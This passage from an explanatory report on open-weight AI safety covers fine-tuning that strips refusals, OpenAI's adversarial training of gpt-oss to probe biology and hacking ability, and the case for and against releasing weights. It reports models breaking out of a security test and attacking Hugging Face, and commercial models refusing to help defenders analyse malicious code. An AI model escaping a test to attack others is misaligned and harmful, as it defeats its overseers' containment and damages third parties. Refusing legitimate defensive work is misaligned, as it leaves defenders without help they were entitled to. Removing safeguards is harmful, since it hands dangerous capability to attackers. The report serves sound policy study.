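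The rest of the evidence is still discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because in earlier outside tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. In the comparison described earlier, Hossain and colleagues also found a large loss of general knowledge for a small gain in resistance.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards expensive. Current methods achieve little by that standard, because even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The methods could still be worth having if they kept customers from removing a model's refusals by accident, but developers can't assume they do, because circuit breaking fails quickly after harmless training.

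### Attacking the model before release

If a determined user can remove the safeguards, a developer should find out what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good data and several million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They created one version that almost never refused, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

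They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, then a leading closed model. The specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level security challenges. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help.

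OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about the specially trained versions. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the experts had marked most urgent.

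This was a much better test than counting the refusals of an unmodified model, and OpenAI used its own strongest training methods. The comparison with rival open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues gave those models no special training, which made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it probably was.

The result applies to one model at one time. A later model starts with more ability, so the same training could take it past a danger level that gpt-oss didn't reach. The finding may not last even for gpt-oss, because anyone can download the weights and later combine them with better training methods or tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its hacking results are probably a lower bound.

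When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, its main open rival was DeepSeek R1, but two stronger Chinese models came out before the testing finished. Their release made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to the risk, although gpt-oss had not changed. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what people can already download, each release can seem acceptable while the total danger keeps rising. For example, ten releases that each raised the danger by 3% would together raise it by 34%.

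Thinking Machines relied on a similar comparison for Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal tests, reviews by four outside organisations, and versions of both models that the company had trained to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offer, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. The company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

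That conclusion is plausible, because several open models score higher than Inkling on reasoning and coding. But the company describes the tests only briefly and gives no scores for the modified versions, so outsiders can't check how close the comparison was. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than is usual for an American lab. The card does report a test of adversarial requests in which Inkling did better than the five other open models listed, but the result applies only to the unmodified model.

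Thinking Machines is also funding research on these gaps. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant, under terms dated 24 August 2026. The suggested topics include classifiers that find hazardous training data without discarding too much ordinary science, safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and estimates of how much an attacker gains from more time, data or computing power. Those estimates would help most with release decisions, because OpenAI's test covered only one well-funded attacker and can't show how much a cheaper attempt would achieve.

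### Whether to release the weights

For many customers, the strongest reason to want open weights is privacy. A hospital can tune a model on patient records without sending them to anyone. OpenAI makes a similar case for health care in poorer countries, where both privacy and cost can rule out a hosted model. A downloaded model also works for as long as someone has the hardware to run it, whereas a provider can retire a hosted one. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also points to greater control over hosting and costs. But the customer then has to run the filters, test each tuned version and respond to failures, and a small hospital may not have the staff to do this well.

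Open weights also help people who work on safety. Researchers needed models they could examine and change to show how shallow refusals are. OpenAI built its policy-reading filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and other defenders can build filters the same way.

An incident in July 2026 shows how open weights can help in an emergency. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an automated attack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. The models had broken out of a security test. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model, which it could do without anyone's approval.

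The case against releasing weights is that attackers get the same freedom as customers, and nobody can take it away later. In September 2026, Anthropic argued for this reason that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips for running open ones.

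Attackers may have an advantage even when defenders have the same model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get every affected organisation to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. A model that speeds up both sides could therefore lead to a lot of damage before the fixes spread, even if it eventually makes software safer.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would prevent this, since attackers could download comparable models from elsewhere. As with restricted access to hacking models, how much the restriction helps depends on how far ahead the withheld model is. *Media Monitor* reports that the best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so withholding even a leading model delays attackers only briefly.

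Thinking Machines proposes using that time to widen access in stages. A developer could start with a small group of users, move to a monitored public service, offer hosted fine-tuning, and release the weights only if the evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial usually wouldn't restrict the training data, because the purpose is to learn what people would do with the weights. The developer could still monitor the results and end the trial. But an attacker who expects the weights to become public soon can wait for them, so a trial without serious misuse is only weak evidence that the release will be safe.
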